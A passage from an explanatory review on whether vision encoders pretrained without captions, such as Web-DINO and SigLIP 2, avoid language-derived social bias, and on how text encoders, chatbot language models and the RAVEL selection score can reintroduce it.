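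Published tests of ImageBind, LanguageBind, CentroBind and GRAM mostly cover recognition and retrieval. None appears to measure social or cultural bias, so the expected differences in bias between the four methods are inferred only from their designs.

### Vision models without captions

Leaving text out of pretraining is the most thorough change. Many developers long assumed that this would reduce performance too much, since CLIP-type encoders worked better in systems that answer questions about pictures. In 2025, Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO to test whether the captions were responsible for that advantage. They used about two billion web pictures and built versions with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained them with the DINOv2 method, in which a network learns to give matching embeddings to different views of the same picture.

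Web-DINO learned from pictures in the MetaCLIP collection, so a CLIP-type model could learn from the same pictures with their captions. Earlier language-free models had usually trained on smaller and narrower collections, which made it hard to separate the effect of captions from that of the pictures. According to Chuang, Li and colleagues, Web-DINO benefited more from scale than models trained with language did. Xie and Alanwar write in their 2026 review that visual representations trained without language now match language-supervised ones.

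Language still influenced which pictures Web-DINO learned from, as it did with ImageNet. Its training data came from MetaCLIP, which selects a picture by matching its caption against a list of 500,000 English words, phrases and titles, mostly from Wikipedia. Training without captions also leaves the stereotypes in the pictures themselves, as the tests of iGPT and SimCLRv2 showed. No study appears to have compared the social or cultural bias of Web-DINO with that of a CLIP-type model trained on the same pictures.

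Developers can also combine the two kinds of training. The last fifth of SigLIP 2's training includes tasks that use only pictures, such as filling in hidden regions. SigLIP 2 scored 77.1 at outlining objects, compared with 72.0 for a SigLIP model of the same size, and its typical error in estimating depth was 0.493, compared with 0.576. Captions rarely mention exact outlines and distances, so the picture-only tasks may well have helped. But SigLIP 2 was also trained to link phrases to regions of a picture, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes.

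### How words come back

People usually want to search or ask questions in words, so someone eventually has to connect a language-free encoder to text. LiT (2022) trains the vision encoder first and can then keep it frozen while the text encoder learns to align with it, which makes vision the anchor.

Because the vision encoder is frozen, captions that omit the difference between the two vessels can't push their image embeddings together. The text encoder can still learn stereotypes, however. If caption writers use "nurse" more readily for women, the text encoder can lower its loss by moving the embedding of "nurse" towards those of pictures of women.

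Chatbots add a language model, with the habits it learned from other text. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) connected 70 vision encoders, some trained only on pictures, to three language models. They first trained a projector on 558,000 examples, then tuned the projector and the language model together on 665,000 more. Even an encoder trained only on pictures thus became part of a system that had learned from a great deal of text. The stereotypes that the *ViD* study attributes to language models could therefore return whichever encoder is used.

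The same study shows a less obvious way for language to regain influence. Yang and colleagues wanted to predict which encoder would work best without building a chatbot for each one. Their score, RAVEL, refines mutual kNN. It evens out the directions in each space before comparing neighbours, so that a few dominant directions do not decide the result, and it compares pictures patch by patch. RAVEL's rank correlation with the finished chatbots' performance was 0.82 to 0.90, compared with 0.36 to 0.47 for ordinary mutual kNN.

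A developer who chooses encoders by this score will favour those that already group pictures as the language model groups captions. Repeated selection of this kind could make the vision models in common use resemble language more closely, even if none of them was trained on text. The rejected encoders might include some that keep distinctions the language model lacks.

Some uses can avoid words. A person can search with a photograph of the vessel they want, and a robot can compare its camera image with a picture of the goal. The results then depend on how the encoder measures similarity, including any bias it learned from its training photographs.
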